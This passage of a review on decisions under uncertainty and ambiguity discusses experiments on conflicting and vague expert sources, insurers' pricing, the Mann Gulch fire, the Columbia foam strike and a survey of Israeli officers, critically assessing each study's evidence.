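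People strongly preferred vague sources to conflicting ones when the outcome was good, but split almost evenly when it was bad. They even leaned towards conflicting sources when a bad outcome was likely or a good one was unlikely, perhaps because one definite, hopeful estimate is more comforting than a vague range. People rated conflicting sources as less credible even when they did not avoid them, so lost credibility cannot fully explain the preference.

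Conflict also affects how uncertain people feel. In Smithson's 2013 experiment, 395 people compared pairs of forecasts, such as the rise in global temperature by 2040. Sixty per cent felt more uncertain when one expert said 2 degrees and the other said 6 than when both said "2 to 6". In another comparison, one expert's range lay inside the other's, and 58 per cent found this pair more uncertain than two identical ranges, although its ranges were narrower on average and so, judged by width alone, less uncertain. Both majorities were modest. Across all the comparisons, perceived conflict and perceived vagueness each added to the feeling of uncertainty, but vagueness had nearly twice the effect.

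### What insurers charge

Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 French actuaries. They charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and more still when the uncertainty came from conflicting sources rather than imprecise ones. Insurers price uncertain probabilities for a living, so they may be less easily swayed than other people by how the uncertainty is presented.

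An American study, *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011), had less clear results. It asked 80 people at insurance companies, most of them actuaries, to imagine insuring 1,000 homes. A severe fire, flood or hurricane would bring a claim of $100,000 per damaged home. Two modelling firms either agreed that the annual chance was 1 per cent, agreed that it was between 0.5 and 2 per cent, or disagreed, one estimating 0.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent. Each participant priced all three hazards, with a different kind of estimate for each. The table gives the average one-year premium per home (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers).

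| Hazard | Both say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Overall, insurers charged 4.5 per cent more under conflict than under imprecision, a difference that chance could easily produce. The increases for flood and hurricane were not statistically significant either. For fire, insurers charged significantly less under conflict. That difference was borderline for one-year contracts but clearer for twenty-year ones, where the premium was 29 per cent lower.

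Conflict and imprecision both raised premiums well above those for an agreed 1 per cent, though some of that increase may have come from insurers averaging the two figures, 0.5 and 2 per cent. The average is 1.25 per cent, so an insurer who used it would expect to lose $1,250 per home instead of $1,000. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they subtracted $1,125, which removes only half of the extra $250. The error does not affect their comparison of conflict with imprecision, because both conditions used the same two figures.

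In the fire scenario, when the modelling firms disagreed, 44 per cent of insurers thought that at least one firm had not done its work well, compared with 17 per cent when the firms agreed on a range. Yet fire premiums were lower when the firms disagreed, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of advisers raised prices. Insurers have long records of house fires, so perhaps they felt able to judge for themselves which firm was closer.

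Disagreement over hurricane estimates did little harm to the firms' reputations. About half of the insurers found it unusual for two firms to agree on an exact figure, and slightly fewer found it unusual for them to disagree. People in the business know that hurricane estimates depend on the choice of climate model. Disagreement may count against experts mainly when listeners think the experts have enough data to agree.

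### Paintings that may be forgeries

In urn experiments, each ball drawn has a clear colour. Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, wanted each observation itself to be in doubt. They asked 470 people to imagine running a gallery that had received two collections of 20 artworks each but had room to hang only one collection. A pair of experts had examined each collection for forgeries. A pair might agree about every work, be unsure about some, or disagree about some. Participants sometimes saw a summary, such as "between 8 and 12" genuine works, and sometimes a table of both experts' verdicts on every work.

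In more than 80 per cent of choices, participants preferred experts who had agreed about everything to experts who were unsure or contradicted each other. When the choice was between unsure and contradictory experts, participants preferred the unsure pair 65 per cent of the time when they saw a summary, but only 57 per cent of the time when they saw the full table. Conflict aversion was therefore weaker when people could see exactly which works the experts disagreed about.

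The participants also estimated how many works were genuine. With the full table, many counted only the works that both experts had accepted. They did this in 49 per cent of estimates when the experts were unsure and 44 per cent when the experts contradicted each other. People were pessimistic in both cases, but not clearly more pessimistic under conflict, so pessimism does not explain why they preferred the unsure pair.

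In 88 per cent of choices between unsure and contradictory experts, people wanted to hang the collection examined by the pair they would rather hire. But hiring experts and choosing a collection are different decisions. Two experts who contradict each other about eight paintings may be a bad choice for the next job, but their disagreement doesn't affect whether the paintings are genuine. Participants chose the experts first, so they may have carried that answer over to the collections.

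In a second study, 556 people compared two kinds of weather forecasting company. One kind sometimes said it could give no clear forecast, and the other sometimes said its models disagreed. Participants preferred the first kind by odds of about 4.4 to 1. Smithson and colleagues then showed them what the weather had been. Both kinds of company had made the same number of definite forecasts and got the same number right, yet the odds rose to 6.5 to 1, and participants judged the first kind more accurate by a similar margin.

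### A preference that reverses

In all of the gallery and weather choices, people compared two sets of sources side by side. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy report in a research poster, *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, that this direct comparison affects which kind of source people prefer. They offered 240 people online a choice between a certain $5 and a lottery with a prize of up to $120. Two sources described the chance of winning, and they either gave the same imprecise range, such as 25 to 75 per cent, or conflicted, with one giving 25 per cent and the other 75. Against the certain $5, people accepted both kinds of lottery about equally often, with a slight lean towards the conflicting ones. When they chose directly between a conflicting lottery and an imprecise one, they took the conflicting one 22 per cent of the time. About 83 per cent of participants reversed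 their preference in this way.

If conflict took a fixed amount off a lottery's value, the loss would appear in both comparisons. The direct choice also gives little information about the size of any loss. When both options have the same average odds and prize, a person has almost nothing else to choose by, so even a slight dislike of conflict can decide every choice. The figure of 22 per cent shows the direction of people's preference, but not how much they would pay to avoid conflict.

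Dan and colleagues think that people normally take conflicting estimates of "25" and "75" to mean that the truth lies somewhere in between, so they treat the conflict as a range. The researchers think people notice that the truth could be one figure or the other only when they see a real range alongside the conflicting estimates. The researchers found no compelling evidence that personality or anticipated regret explained the aversion to conflict, though most participants avoided conflict so consistently that there was little variation to explain.

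A patient whose two doctors contradict each other seldom has two vague doctors to compare them with, so a choice between conflicting sources and a certain payment is closer to ordinary life than a choice between conflicting and vague sources. On this evidence, people would mostly treat conflicting estimates like a wide range, and conflict would become a distinct problem only when something draws attention to the contradiction.

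Two other experiments suggest that this is too simple. In *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* (Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues, 2015), people in a brain scanner could take $3 or try to win $10 by guessing the type of card they would draw from a deck of 100. For some decks, they knew only that, say, six cards belonged to either of two types. For others, they received two contradictory counts, such as one that gave two cards of the first type and four of the second, and another that gave the reverse. Participants never had to choose between a vague deck and a contradictory one, but they avoided betting on the doubtful cards more often when the counts conflicted. The vague description allowed for anything from none to six cards of a type, while the conflicting counts allowed for only two or four. If people treated conflicting counts as just a range of possible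 numbers, they should have avoided the doubtful cards more often in the vague decks, where the range was wider.

People's attitudes to conflict and imprecision also did not correlate, and they were associated with activity in different parts of the brain. The analysis covered only 32 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Each participant also saw both kinds of deck in the same session, which may have made the contradictions more noticeable.

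The other experiment ruled out that possibility by showing each participant only one kind of information. It also used human sources, whom participants could distrust.

### Distrust of the sources

Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, describe two layers of doubt in a disagreement. People doubt the facts, as they also do when sources are vague, and they doubt the people reporting them, which contradiction makes worse. On this account, conflict makes the sources less credible, which makes people feel less certain and then like the option less. Doubt about the facts may take years of research to resolve, but a source can address its credibility immediately by being open about its funding, motives and evidence.

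In the first experiment, 100 people evaluated a new medicine, a gamble, a stock and a pair of headphones. Half read that two bloggers both put the chance of a good result at 30 to 70 per cent, and the other half read that one put it at 30 per cent and the other at 70. Participants then compared each option with known chances of success until they found one they thought equally good. The average was 45 per cent for the vague bloggers and 38 per cent for the contradictory ones. Credibility was 41 out of 100 for the vague bloggers and 24 for the contradictory ones. In a statistical model, the lower credibility accounted for about a third of the difference in value.

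Nobody in this experiment could compare conflict with imprecision, so conflict aversion can arise without a direct comparison. The result may differ from the lottery result because of the sources. A blogger who claims to have tested a medicine can be careless or dishonest, and someone who distrusts both bloggers must rely on her own guess. If she thinks most new medicines do little, she has good reason to value this one at less than 50 per cent. However, the choices here were hypothetical, whereas people in the scanner bet for real money.

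Zhu and colleagues varied the sources' credibility to test whether it causes the aversion. In a second experiment, with 195 people, they told some participants that the sources were doctors and others that they were politicians. Participants trusted doctors more and valued the medicine more highly when the information came from them. But doctors lost 11 points of credibility when they contradicted each other, as did sources with no stated occupation, and the medicine still lost value. More than a third of participants found contradictory sources at least as credible as vague ones.

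A third experiment tried to cancel the loss. All 240 participants first valued a medicine described by two vague sources whose occupations were not stated. They then valued one described by two contradictory sources. Some participants learned immediately that these sources were doctors, and others learned it after giving a first answer. The table shows the known chance of success that participants thought was as good as each medicine.

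| When people learned that the contradictory sources were doctors | Vague sources | Contradictory sources, first answer | Contradictory sources, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 42.7% | 39.9% | 39.3% |
| After the first answer | 44.7% | 37.8% | 42.4% |

In the group that learned late, credibility fell from 54 to 39 and then returned to 55. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the late information eliminated the aversion while the early information only weakened it. But the late group's final valuation was still 2.3 points below its valuation for the vague sources, and the early group's first valuation was 2.9 points below. These gaps are nearly the same size, although only the larger was statistically significant. People in the late group may also have guessed that they were supposed to raise their answer, since they had just learned one new, favourable fact. Answering again made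 no difference in the early group, but that group had learned nothing new.

A larger difficulty is that the third experiment presented only the contradictory sources as doctors. In the second experiment, vague sources also gained credibility when people learned that they were doctors, and people valued the medicine at 46 per cent with vague doctors and 41 per cent with contradictory ones. The third experiment therefore shows that extra credibility can offset disagreement, but not that disagreement lowers the medicine's value by reducing credibility.

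Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Decision making under conflictive uncertainty*, reports four experiments with the same conclusion, that blocking the loss of credibility weakens or removes the aversion. The thesis also tested the measures researchers use for such preferences. When people answered only once, the measures agreed poorly, and the same person's answers changed too much from one occasion to the next. Repeated measurement gave better results, and the measure in the table captured group averages consistently. The evidence that people dislike conflict on average is therefore stronger than the evidence about which people do.

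### Conflicting answers and conflicting meanings

In most of these studies, the question is clear and the sources answer it in numbers. For example, a painting is either genuine or not, and a damaged home leads to a claim of $100,000. By the test in the first section, the studies therefore usually involve uncertainty rather than ambiguity. If one expert says that a medicine works for 25 per cent of patients and another says 75 per cent, a large trial could settle the matter.

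*The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* looks further into why experts disagree, using climate forecasts in which two experts predict the same thing. The study varies whether the forecasts are precise or vague, whether they conflict, and whether they come from one climate model or two. Forecasts from one model can differ because the experts started it from different conditions, while forecasts from two models can also differ because the models represent the climate differently.

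The two doctors at the start of this section might not disagree. One may count a treatment as a success if the patient is back at work after a year, and the other if the pain has eased after a month. Both figures could then be correct, and asking a third doctor would only add another figure. The patient needs to find out what each doctor counts as success and decide which result matters to her. Similarly, the bloggers in the medicine scenario reported how many sufferers "show improvement" without saying what counted as improvement. On the questionnaire, participants could rate the bloggers' credibility and their own certainty, but they could not ask what the bloggers meant.

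## Field studies and accident reports

In the experiments, the researcher supplied the question, but people at work often have to decide for themselves what the question is. Some researchers have watched them do this in ordinary offices, and others have studied the records that inquiries collect after accidents.

### Twenty-five strategic decisions

Until the 1970s, most research on decisions in organisations dealt with routine operating choices, which are easy to describe and count. Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976), in *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*, studied 25 large decisions for which organisations had no ready procedure. They argued that textbooks describe uncertainty, where people know their options and are unsure only of the results, while the managers they studied faced ambiguity, where almost nothing was settled at the start, not even what the problem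 was.

Mintzberg and his co-authors divided the decision process into three phases. In identification, people notice that something calls for a decision and try to diagnose it. In development, they search for a ready-made solution or design one. In selection, they narrow the options, choose by analysis, judgment or bargaining, and obtain approval. The process seldom runs through these phases without interruption. Nickols's diagram of the model in *Strategic Decision Making* (2015) includes interruptions from inside the organisation, from outside it, and from new options that turn up late.

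Suppose a bus company is about to order ten more buses when it hears that the council may build a tram line. The news is accurate and relevant, but the managers now have to reconsider whether they need more buses at all, and it doesn't help them choose between two makes. Nutt and Wilson (2010), in *Handbook of Decision Making*, describe strategic decisions since Mintzberg's study as involving both ambiguity about how to find a solution and uncertainty in the solution itself.

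The study describes how the decisions were made but doesn't show whether managers who spent longer on diagnosis chose better. Mintzberg himself later questioned its basic unit, the decision. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) argued that research on organisations had been held back by the assumption that decisions are identifiable events, produced by processes that researchers can isolate. If they are right, the count of 25 decisions, rather than 15 or 40, is partly a matter of judgment.

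### Analysts whose reports seldom settled anything

For *Order Without Design* (1989), Martha Feldman observed policy analysts at the US Department of Energy whose job was to write reports for decision-makers. The analysts kept writing even though their reports rarely settled a decision and many of them doubted that anyone used the reports.

Feldman thought the reports instead helped the department interpret issues. Before a paper could go to senior officials, other offices with an interest in the subject had to agree to it, and they often disagreed about what the issue was. One office might see oil imports as a question of national security, for instance, and another as a question of household bills. By negotiating the wording, the offices reached an interpretation that several of them could accept, or at least made clear where they differed. The department also accumulated these interpretations,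 and officials could use them when an issue suddenly became urgent.

This is close to what Daft and Lengel recommended for equivocal problems, except that the analysts did much of their arguing through documents. The weakness of Feldman's account is that almost any report can count as a contribution to interpretation, even one that nobody reads. A stricter test would check whether later decisions used the categories set up in earlier papers.

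### Why organisations collect more than they use

In the standard theory, information is valuable only if it might change a decision, and its value is limited to the benefit of that change. Organisations do not seem to follow this theory. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Feldman and March drew on earlier studies in which people gathered information that had little relevance to any decision, collected some of it after they had decided, and asked for more while ignoring what they had.

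They offered several explanations. The manager who requests a report often does not pay for it. If a decision turns out badly, critics are more likely to blame her for asking for too little information than for asking for too much. People also scan their surroundings for surprises with no particular decision in mind. Much of the information comes from colleagues who want a certain outcome, so a sensible reader discounts it. Finally, asking for information is a way of looking competent. According to a summary of the paper on the management blog Eight to Late (2012), the volume of information becomes a measure of the decision-maker's competence.

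A request for more data is therefore poor evidence that an organisation faces uncertainty, since managers may want the data to protect themselves. But some seemingly wasteful data gathering makes sense under ambiguity, because a person who does not know which facts will matter cannot work out in advance what each is worth. If the bakery owner had regularly read council notices for no special reason, she would have known about the diverted buses.

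### The fire in Mann Gulch

On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires, landed in Mann Gulch, Montana. The spotters on their plane expected a "10:00 fire", one that a crew can surround by ten the next morning. Less than two hours after the landing, the fire overran the men, and 13 died. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) argues that the men lost both their understanding of what was happening and the means to form a new one.

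The crew landed at about 4:10 p.m. The parachute on their radio failed to open, and the radio smashed on the ground. They met a ranger, Jim Harrison, who had been fighting the fire alone, and ate supper. They set off at about 5:10. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead with Harrison and began to worry that the thick forest near the landing place was a death trap. He told his second-in-command, William Hellman, to lead the crew across to the north side of the gulch and down towards the river. Dodge and Harrison ate a quick meal, and Dodge returned to the front of the line at 5:40.

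Dodge then saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was burning 200 yards ahead. He turned the men round and led them up a slope that rose 76 feet for every 100 feet forward, through grass two and a half feet high. The flames behind them were 30 feet tall and soon moving at 610 feet (about 200 yards) a minute. Dodge shouted to the men to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in front of them and told them to lie down where it had burned, because the main fire would have no grass left to burn there. Nobody joined him. Dodge survived in the ashes, and Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey escaped through a crevice in the ridge.

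The crew had no radio, only Dodge saw the fire cross the gulch, and smoke hid much of the rest. The signals they did have conflicted. The flames on the south side looked fierce, but Dodge had stopped to eat and one of the men, David Navon, was taking photographs. The river was the way to safety, but Dodge led them away from it. Meanwhile, the fire was changing from a routine job into something none of them had faced before, and the leadership had passed from Dodge to Hellman and back.

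Before 5:40, the 1949 crew needed to know where the fire was burning, and more data would have helped. A lookout on higher ground might have told them in time. When Dodge, the foreman, lit his own fire, more data of the same kind would have been useless. The men could see exactly what he was doing, but they didn't know what such a fire was for, and one survivor thought that he had "gone nuts". By Weick's account, crews have since received both backup radios and training in escape fires. The radios address uncertainty about where a fire is, and the training helps firefighters understand an act like Dodge's.

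Weick thinks the order to drop their tools left the men unsure who they were, since a firefighter without tools is just a person in danger. In his view, the crew then stopped being a group, and its members panicked as a result. He notes that Sallee and Rumsey stayed together and lived, but two men are a small sample, and they happened to find a gap in the ridge. The men had simpler reasons for ignoring Dodge, since the noise was deafening, they had spread out, and he was asking them to walk towards flames. Running for the ridge saved two of them, so it was not an absurd choice for people who had never heard of an escape fire.

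### How good the Mann Gulch evidence is

Weick relied on *Young Men and Fire*, a 1992 book by Norman Maclean, rather than investigating the fire himself. Maclean began collecting documents in 1976, when Dodge had been dead for more than twenty years. Sallee and Rumsey returned to the gulch with Maclean in 1978, and he compared their memories with physical traces such as a wooden cross that marked the place where Dodge lit his fire. They remembered what happened after they reached safety more accurately than the earlier events, on which Weick's argument depends.

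The time of the deaths is in doubt. The official time, 5:56, comes from Harrison's watch, whose hands had melted in place. Another watch stopped at 5:42, and testimony from a ranger near the river suggested a time closer to 5:30. A member of the Forest Service inquiry later persuaded this ranger and both survivors to change their testimony about the timing. If 5:42 is right and Dodge rejoined the line at 5:40, the men had two minutes instead of sixteen, which leaves little time for a gradual loss of meaning. Some of the other times may also be wrong.

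Weick defends the evidence by pointing out that Maclean combined interviews, documents, physical traces and mathematical models of how fire spreads. He calculates that these sources counter 12 of the 15 threats to validity on a standard list. They support Maclean's reconstruction of where the men and the fire were, but give much less support to claims about what the men who died were thinking.

A blog post, *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), asks whether Weick's analysis of Mann Gulch is empirically right, given how much theory and practical advice now rests on it. It notes that people sometimes defend Weick by saying he is not really making empirical claims and only wants "to get people to think". If so, his essay may still be worth reading, but it is not evidence about how crews behave.

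In *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) look for the same pattern in a 2013 Arizona fire that killed 19 firefighters. They think work since Weick's essay has concentrated on how people interpret a situation after their own actions have helped to shape it, and has neglected the actions themselves.

### How foam became a repair job

The space shuttle *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a block of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had entered through a hole the foam had made in the wing's leading edge.

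The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the interpretation of foam strikes on the shuttle changed over two decades. The original design rules allowed no debris from the tank, but foam came off on most flights, and shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their heat-resistant tiles. As crews kept landing safely, engineers and managers came to see foam damage as a matter of repair.

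The largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near where the tank joined the shuttle. The ramp had lost foam on at least six earlier flights, and on two of them nobody noticed until after the accident. The last of these losses was in October 2002. Managers asked for a report on its cause instead of classing it as an "in-flight anomaly", which NASA would have had to resolve before the next launch. The report's deadline eventually slipped until after *Columbia*'s planned return.

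The six safe landings were weak evidence that the foam was harmless. If each loss of foam had a one in ten chance of destroying the shuttle, all six flights would still land safely more than half the time. Linda Ham, who chaired the management team for *Columbia*'s flight, wrote five days after the launch that the rationale for continuing to fly "was lousy then and still is", though she had not challenged it at the meeting that approved it.

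### One event under two rules

NASA called a problem "in-family" if people had met it before and believed they understood it, and "out-of-family" if it lay outside their experience. Dunbar and Garud (2009), in *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning*, argue that NASA judged its work by two standards, crew safety and the launch schedule. Engineers who thought first about safety saw a strike larger than any on record, while managers, who had to keep flights on time for the International Space Station, saw another case of foam loss.

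United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran much of the shuttle's operation, classed the strike as out-of-family, which under NASA's procedures should have put a "Tiger Team" with defined powers in charge. Instead, the engineers became a Debris Assessment Team that no senior manager directed. The table shows how the two groups' readings developed.

| January 2003 | Engineers | Managers |
|---|---|---|
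| 17th | Photo analysts notice the strike, suspect damage and ask for pictures of the wing in orbit | Record a low level of concern before anyone has done an analysis |
| 18th and 19th | Boeing engineers run a damage model, which predicts holes deeper than the tiles, but they discount the result | Hold no meeting over the holiday weekend |
| 21st | The debris team agrees that it needs pictures, because its answers could range from acceptable to "horrible" | Ham says that "there is not much we can do about it" during the flight |
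| 22nd | The team learns that there will be no pictures and takes this as a final answer | Ham finds nobody with an official "requirement" for pictures and stops the request |
| 23rd | The team finishes its estimates of where the foam went | Mission Control tells the crew that there is "absolutely no concern for entry" |
| 24th | The team reports no threat to safety, but stresses how uncertain it is | Hear a short spoken summary, and approve minutes that omit the strike |

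The cancellation on 22 January was a confusing signal. Ham was responding partly to an earlier request by the photo analysts, which another manager had taken up with the Defense Department. The debris team did not know this and thought that she had rejected its own request. Some of its members had also heard that they must show a "mandatory" need to get pictures, but they could not prove that the wing was in danger without the pictures. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later asked what "mandatory" meant, most of them shrugged.

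### A damage model outside its range

Boeing's Crater model was a formula for predicting how deep a piece of debris would go into a tile, based on the debris's size, shape, density and speed and the tile's strength. Engineers had checked it against tests with pieces of up to three cubic inches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board puts the block that hit *Columbia* at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the largest test piece. The formula was validated for pieces up to two inches in diameter, but the analysis used six.

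Crater had overestimated the damage in the small tests, so engineers called it conservative. When it predicted that the foam had gone through the tiles, they concluded that the real damage must be less. They also pointed out that the formula ignored a tough layer at the bottom of each tile. But nobody had tested whether Crater still overestimated damage from a piece 400 times larger. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here.

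Within its tested range, Crater gave a noisy signal, because engineers knew roughly how it erred. For *Columbia* the signal was ambiguous, because the alarming result could mean either serious damage or a harmless exaggeration. The engineers chose the second reading by assuming that Crater would err as it had before. They could have tested this assumption by firing a large block of foam at some tiles, but not by rerunning Crater.

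For the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, the engineers used a similar formula, which they had calibrated on ice. It predicted a hole if the debris hit at more than 15 degrees. Only one of the paths they calculated reached the panels, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that it would not break through even at that angle. Some were uncomfortable with this judgment, but the engineers did no further analysis of the panels and concentrated on the tiles. Later tests, whose findings Spaceflight Now reproduced, showed that impacts like the one on *Columbia* could exceed the panels' strength.

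### Whether pictures would have saved the crew

Whether the wing had a hole was a clear question with a definite answer. None of the cameras at launch had shown the impact clearly. One lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus and another showed only the top of the wing. Military telescopes or satellites might have provided a better view, and an astronaut on a spacewalk could have looked at the wing directly. This was uncertainty in the first section's sense, and NASA did not reduce it.

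Feldman and March described organisations that collect unnecessary information, but here managers turned down information they needed. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Nobody had checked whether this was true. If it had been, the pictures could not have affected any decision about the flight, and refusing them would have been consistent with the standard theory of information.

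The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA to work out whether the crew could have been rescued or the wing repaired in orbit. NASA assumed that managers would request pictures by 18 January, the third day of the flight, that the pictures would be inconclusive, and that a spacewalk on the fifth day would then reveal the hole in the wing. By resting and saving supplies, the crew could have stayed in orbit until 15 February. Another shuttle, *Atlantis*, could have been ready by 10 February if staff had worked round the clock and nothing had gone wrong. The Board called this rescue challenging but feasible. Repairing the wing looked much riskier.

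The plan required managers to be certain about the damage before the seventh day, 22 January. The photo analysts' request on 17 January came early enough for that, but the debris team's formal request came only on the afternoon of the 21st. Even if Ham had approved it at once, the pictures might have arrived too late or shown too little. A prompt spacewalk was probably the best chance of finding out in time, but managers would have ordered one only if they already took the strike seriously. In that sense, their existing reading of the foam determined which questions seemed worth answering.

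How far this makes *Columbia* a case of ambiguity is debatable. Dunbar and Garud think the two standards left the meaning of the strike indeterminate, so nobody acted. But the emails from 22 January are evidence against part of this account. Ham asked whether she could say that foam could never cause dangerous damage. A senior engineer replied "NO" and listed the leading-edge panels among the most critical areas. By then the managers had the right question. They also seem to have been quite confident in their answer, so the two groups disagreed more than any manager doubted.

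The Board blamed managers who "displayed no interest in understanding a problem and its implications", though it also blamed the organisation that had shaped them. Beck and Plowman (2009), in *The Role of Middle Managers in Animating and Guiding Organizational Interpretation*, point to the lack of meaningful involvement by middle managers at each stage of interpretation. All these explanations draw on much the same events, and even many more emails from that fortnight might not show which is right.

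### Hindsight and cases with bad endings

Accident investigators start out knowing which signal mattered. Dunbar and Garud cite the sociologist Barry Turner's point that investigators study the problem as the disaster has defined it, not as it appeared to people beforehand. On 21 January, Ham's team discussed a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before it reached the foam. NASA had listed 5,396 hazards for the shuttle and put 4,222 of them in its most critical categories. The Board counted eight missed opportunities to discover the damage to *Columbia*. Judging the managers fairly would also require counting the other warnings engineers raised, on this flight and earlier ones, that came to nothing.

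The Board nearly made a mistake of this kind itself. It noticed that five of the seven known losses of bipod foam had happened on *Columbia*, and considered faulting NASA for missing the pattern. Then it realised that *Columbia* had carried the right cameras more often than most of the other shuttles, and concluded that the pattern was probably due to better photography. This explains some of the pattern, but perhaps not all of it. The Board's counts show that *Columbia* lost foam on 5 of its 26 flights with pictures of the ramp, and the other shuttles on 2 of 47. Chance alone would give *Columbia* a share at least that large about one time in twenty.

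Researchers also tend to choose cases because they ended badly. Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, looks for missed warnings in the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapses of Enron and Barings Bank, the withdrawal of the drug Vioxx, a children's hospital in Boston and the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*. Such cases can show how people misread a signal, but not how often the same kind of misreading causes harm. After the foam loss in October 2002, managers reasoned much as they did about *Columbia* three months later, and the next shuttle came home safely. Few people would have studied their reasoning if *Columbia* had also returned safely.

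Mintzberg's study of 25 decisions and Feldman's study of energy reports are less open to this objection because neither researcher set out to explain a disaster. But no accident board later established which reading was right, so the studies provide little evidence of whether the people involved interpreted their situation well.

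## Surveys and self-reports

In the field studies, the researchers judged whether people faced uncertainty or ambiguity. Other researchers have asked people directly what they were unsure about and what they did next. If the distinction matters in practice, the answers should separate the two, and people should tend to respond differently to each.

### What 102 officers were unsure about

Lipshitz and Strauss, who collected the fourteen definitions in the first section, also studied what uncertainty means to people who make decisions at work. They asked 102 students at the Israel Defense Forces' staff college, most of them male officers ranking from captain to lieutenant colonel, to describe a decision they had made under uncertainty during their service. The students wrote their accounts before their course on decision-making began, and nobody defined "decision" or "uncertainty" for them.

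Lipshitz and Strauss sorted the doubts in these accounts by source. For example, a company commander who doesn't know how many tanks are behind a hill has incomplete information. If his scouts report engine noise and he can't tell whether the enemy is preparing to attack or to leave, he has inadequate understanding. If he understands the situation but has to choose between two equally dangerous routes, he faces what Lipshitz and Strauss call undifferentiated alternatives. The first problem is a case of uncertainty, and the second is close to ambiguity. The third is neither, because he has no doubt about the facts or their meaning.

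The accounts contained 122 pairs of a doubt and a response. Of the doubts, 54 (44 per cent) came from inadequate understanding, 36 (30 per cent) from incomplete information and 32 (26 per cent) from undifferentiated alternatives. In 33 of the 54 cases of inadequate understanding, the officer had equivocal information, and in the rest the situation was new or changing quickly. People asked about "uncertainty" therefore wrote more often about not understanding what they saw than about missing facts.

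However, the coders drew the distinction, since the officers had one word for all of it. The accounts seem to contain the difference, because a second coder who independently read 40 of them mostly agreed with the first (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The boundary is debatable in places. Lipshitz and Strauss counted unreliable information as incomplete information, but a signal whose reliability is unknown is ambiguous in the sense used here, which affects eight of the 36 cases.

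### What they did about it

Lipshitz and Strauss grouped the responses into five strategies. Officers could reduce the doubt by collecting information, asking for advice or following doctrine. They could reason by assumption, filling the gap with a belief that fits the known facts and dropping it if new evidence contradicts it. They could forestall trouble, usually by preparing for a particular bad outcome. They could weigh the pros and cons of their options. Or they could suppress the doubt by ignoring it, trusting a hunch or taking a gamble.

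| Response | Incomplete information (36) | Inadequate understanding (54) | Undifferentiated alternatives (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the doubt | 7 (19%) | 20 (37%) | 3 (9%) |
| Reasoning by assumption | 12 (33%) | 13 (24%) | 2 (6%) |
| Forestalling | 8 (22%) | 13 (24%) | 7 (22%) |
| Weighing pros and cons | 4 (11%) | 4 (7%) | 15 (47%) |
| Suppressing the doubt | 5 (14%) | 4 (7%) | 5 (16%) |

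Lipshitz and Strauss conclude that people match their response to the kind of doubt they face. Across their whole table of doubts and responses, the link is clear, and chance would produce one this strong less than once in a thousand times. But nearly two-thirds of it comes from the last column, where officers with two similar options weighed them against each other, as one would expect. The same test on the first two columns alone, which correspond to uncertainty and ambiguity, finds no clear difference, since chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed almost 40 per cent of the time. The paper also overstates the contrast because it reports that 4 per cent of officers met inadequate understanding with assumptions, when its own counts (13 of 54) give 24 per cent.

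The officers tried to reduce their doubt more often when they did not understand the situation than when they lacked facts. This also fits poorly with Daft and Lengel, who expected people to collect data under uncertainty and to talk under equivocality, but it may not contradict them, since "reducing" covers both gathering facts and asking a colleague. Across all 122 cases, 14 officers collected information, 10 sought advice or backing and 6 relied on doctrine, but the paper does not break these figures down by the source of the doubt.

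Few officers admitted to suppressing their doubts, perhaps because it looks bad. Suppression can also pass for information gathering. Lipshitz and Strauss cite the economist Ely Devons, who noticed that Britain's National Coal Board published volumes of statistics to support its plans, although the figures did little to reduce the uncertainty. He compared their function to that of magic and divination. Similarly, an officer who asked for reports and then ignored them could honestly write that he had gathered information.

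Lipshitz and Strauss also cite a study in which fighter pilots reasoned by assumption in two opposite ways. When their sensors confirmed a threat but could not identify it, pilots assumed the worst. They treated the failure to identify it as evidence, much as a Bayesian would, and reasoned that the threat was probably new and so probably more dangerous than known ones. When the sensors could not confirm a threat, pilots assumed there was none, because avoiding a possible threat would almost certainly expose them to known ones. Some still sped up as a precaution.

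Lipshitz and Strauss built a hypothetical sequence from their results and earlier models. People first try to understand the situation. If they fail, they look for more information, and if none is available, they come to see the problem as missing information and fill the gap with assumptions. They weigh options only when they have more than one good one, and suppress the doubt as a last resort. On this account, a person may describe the same doubt differently at different stages of working on it, so an officer's description may depend on which moment he remembers. Their study could not test the sequence because it used only the first response to each doubt. Van den Heuvel, Alison and Power (2014) later applied the scheme to a police team in a hostage negotiation exercise, where researchers do not have to rely on memory.

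### Milliken's three types

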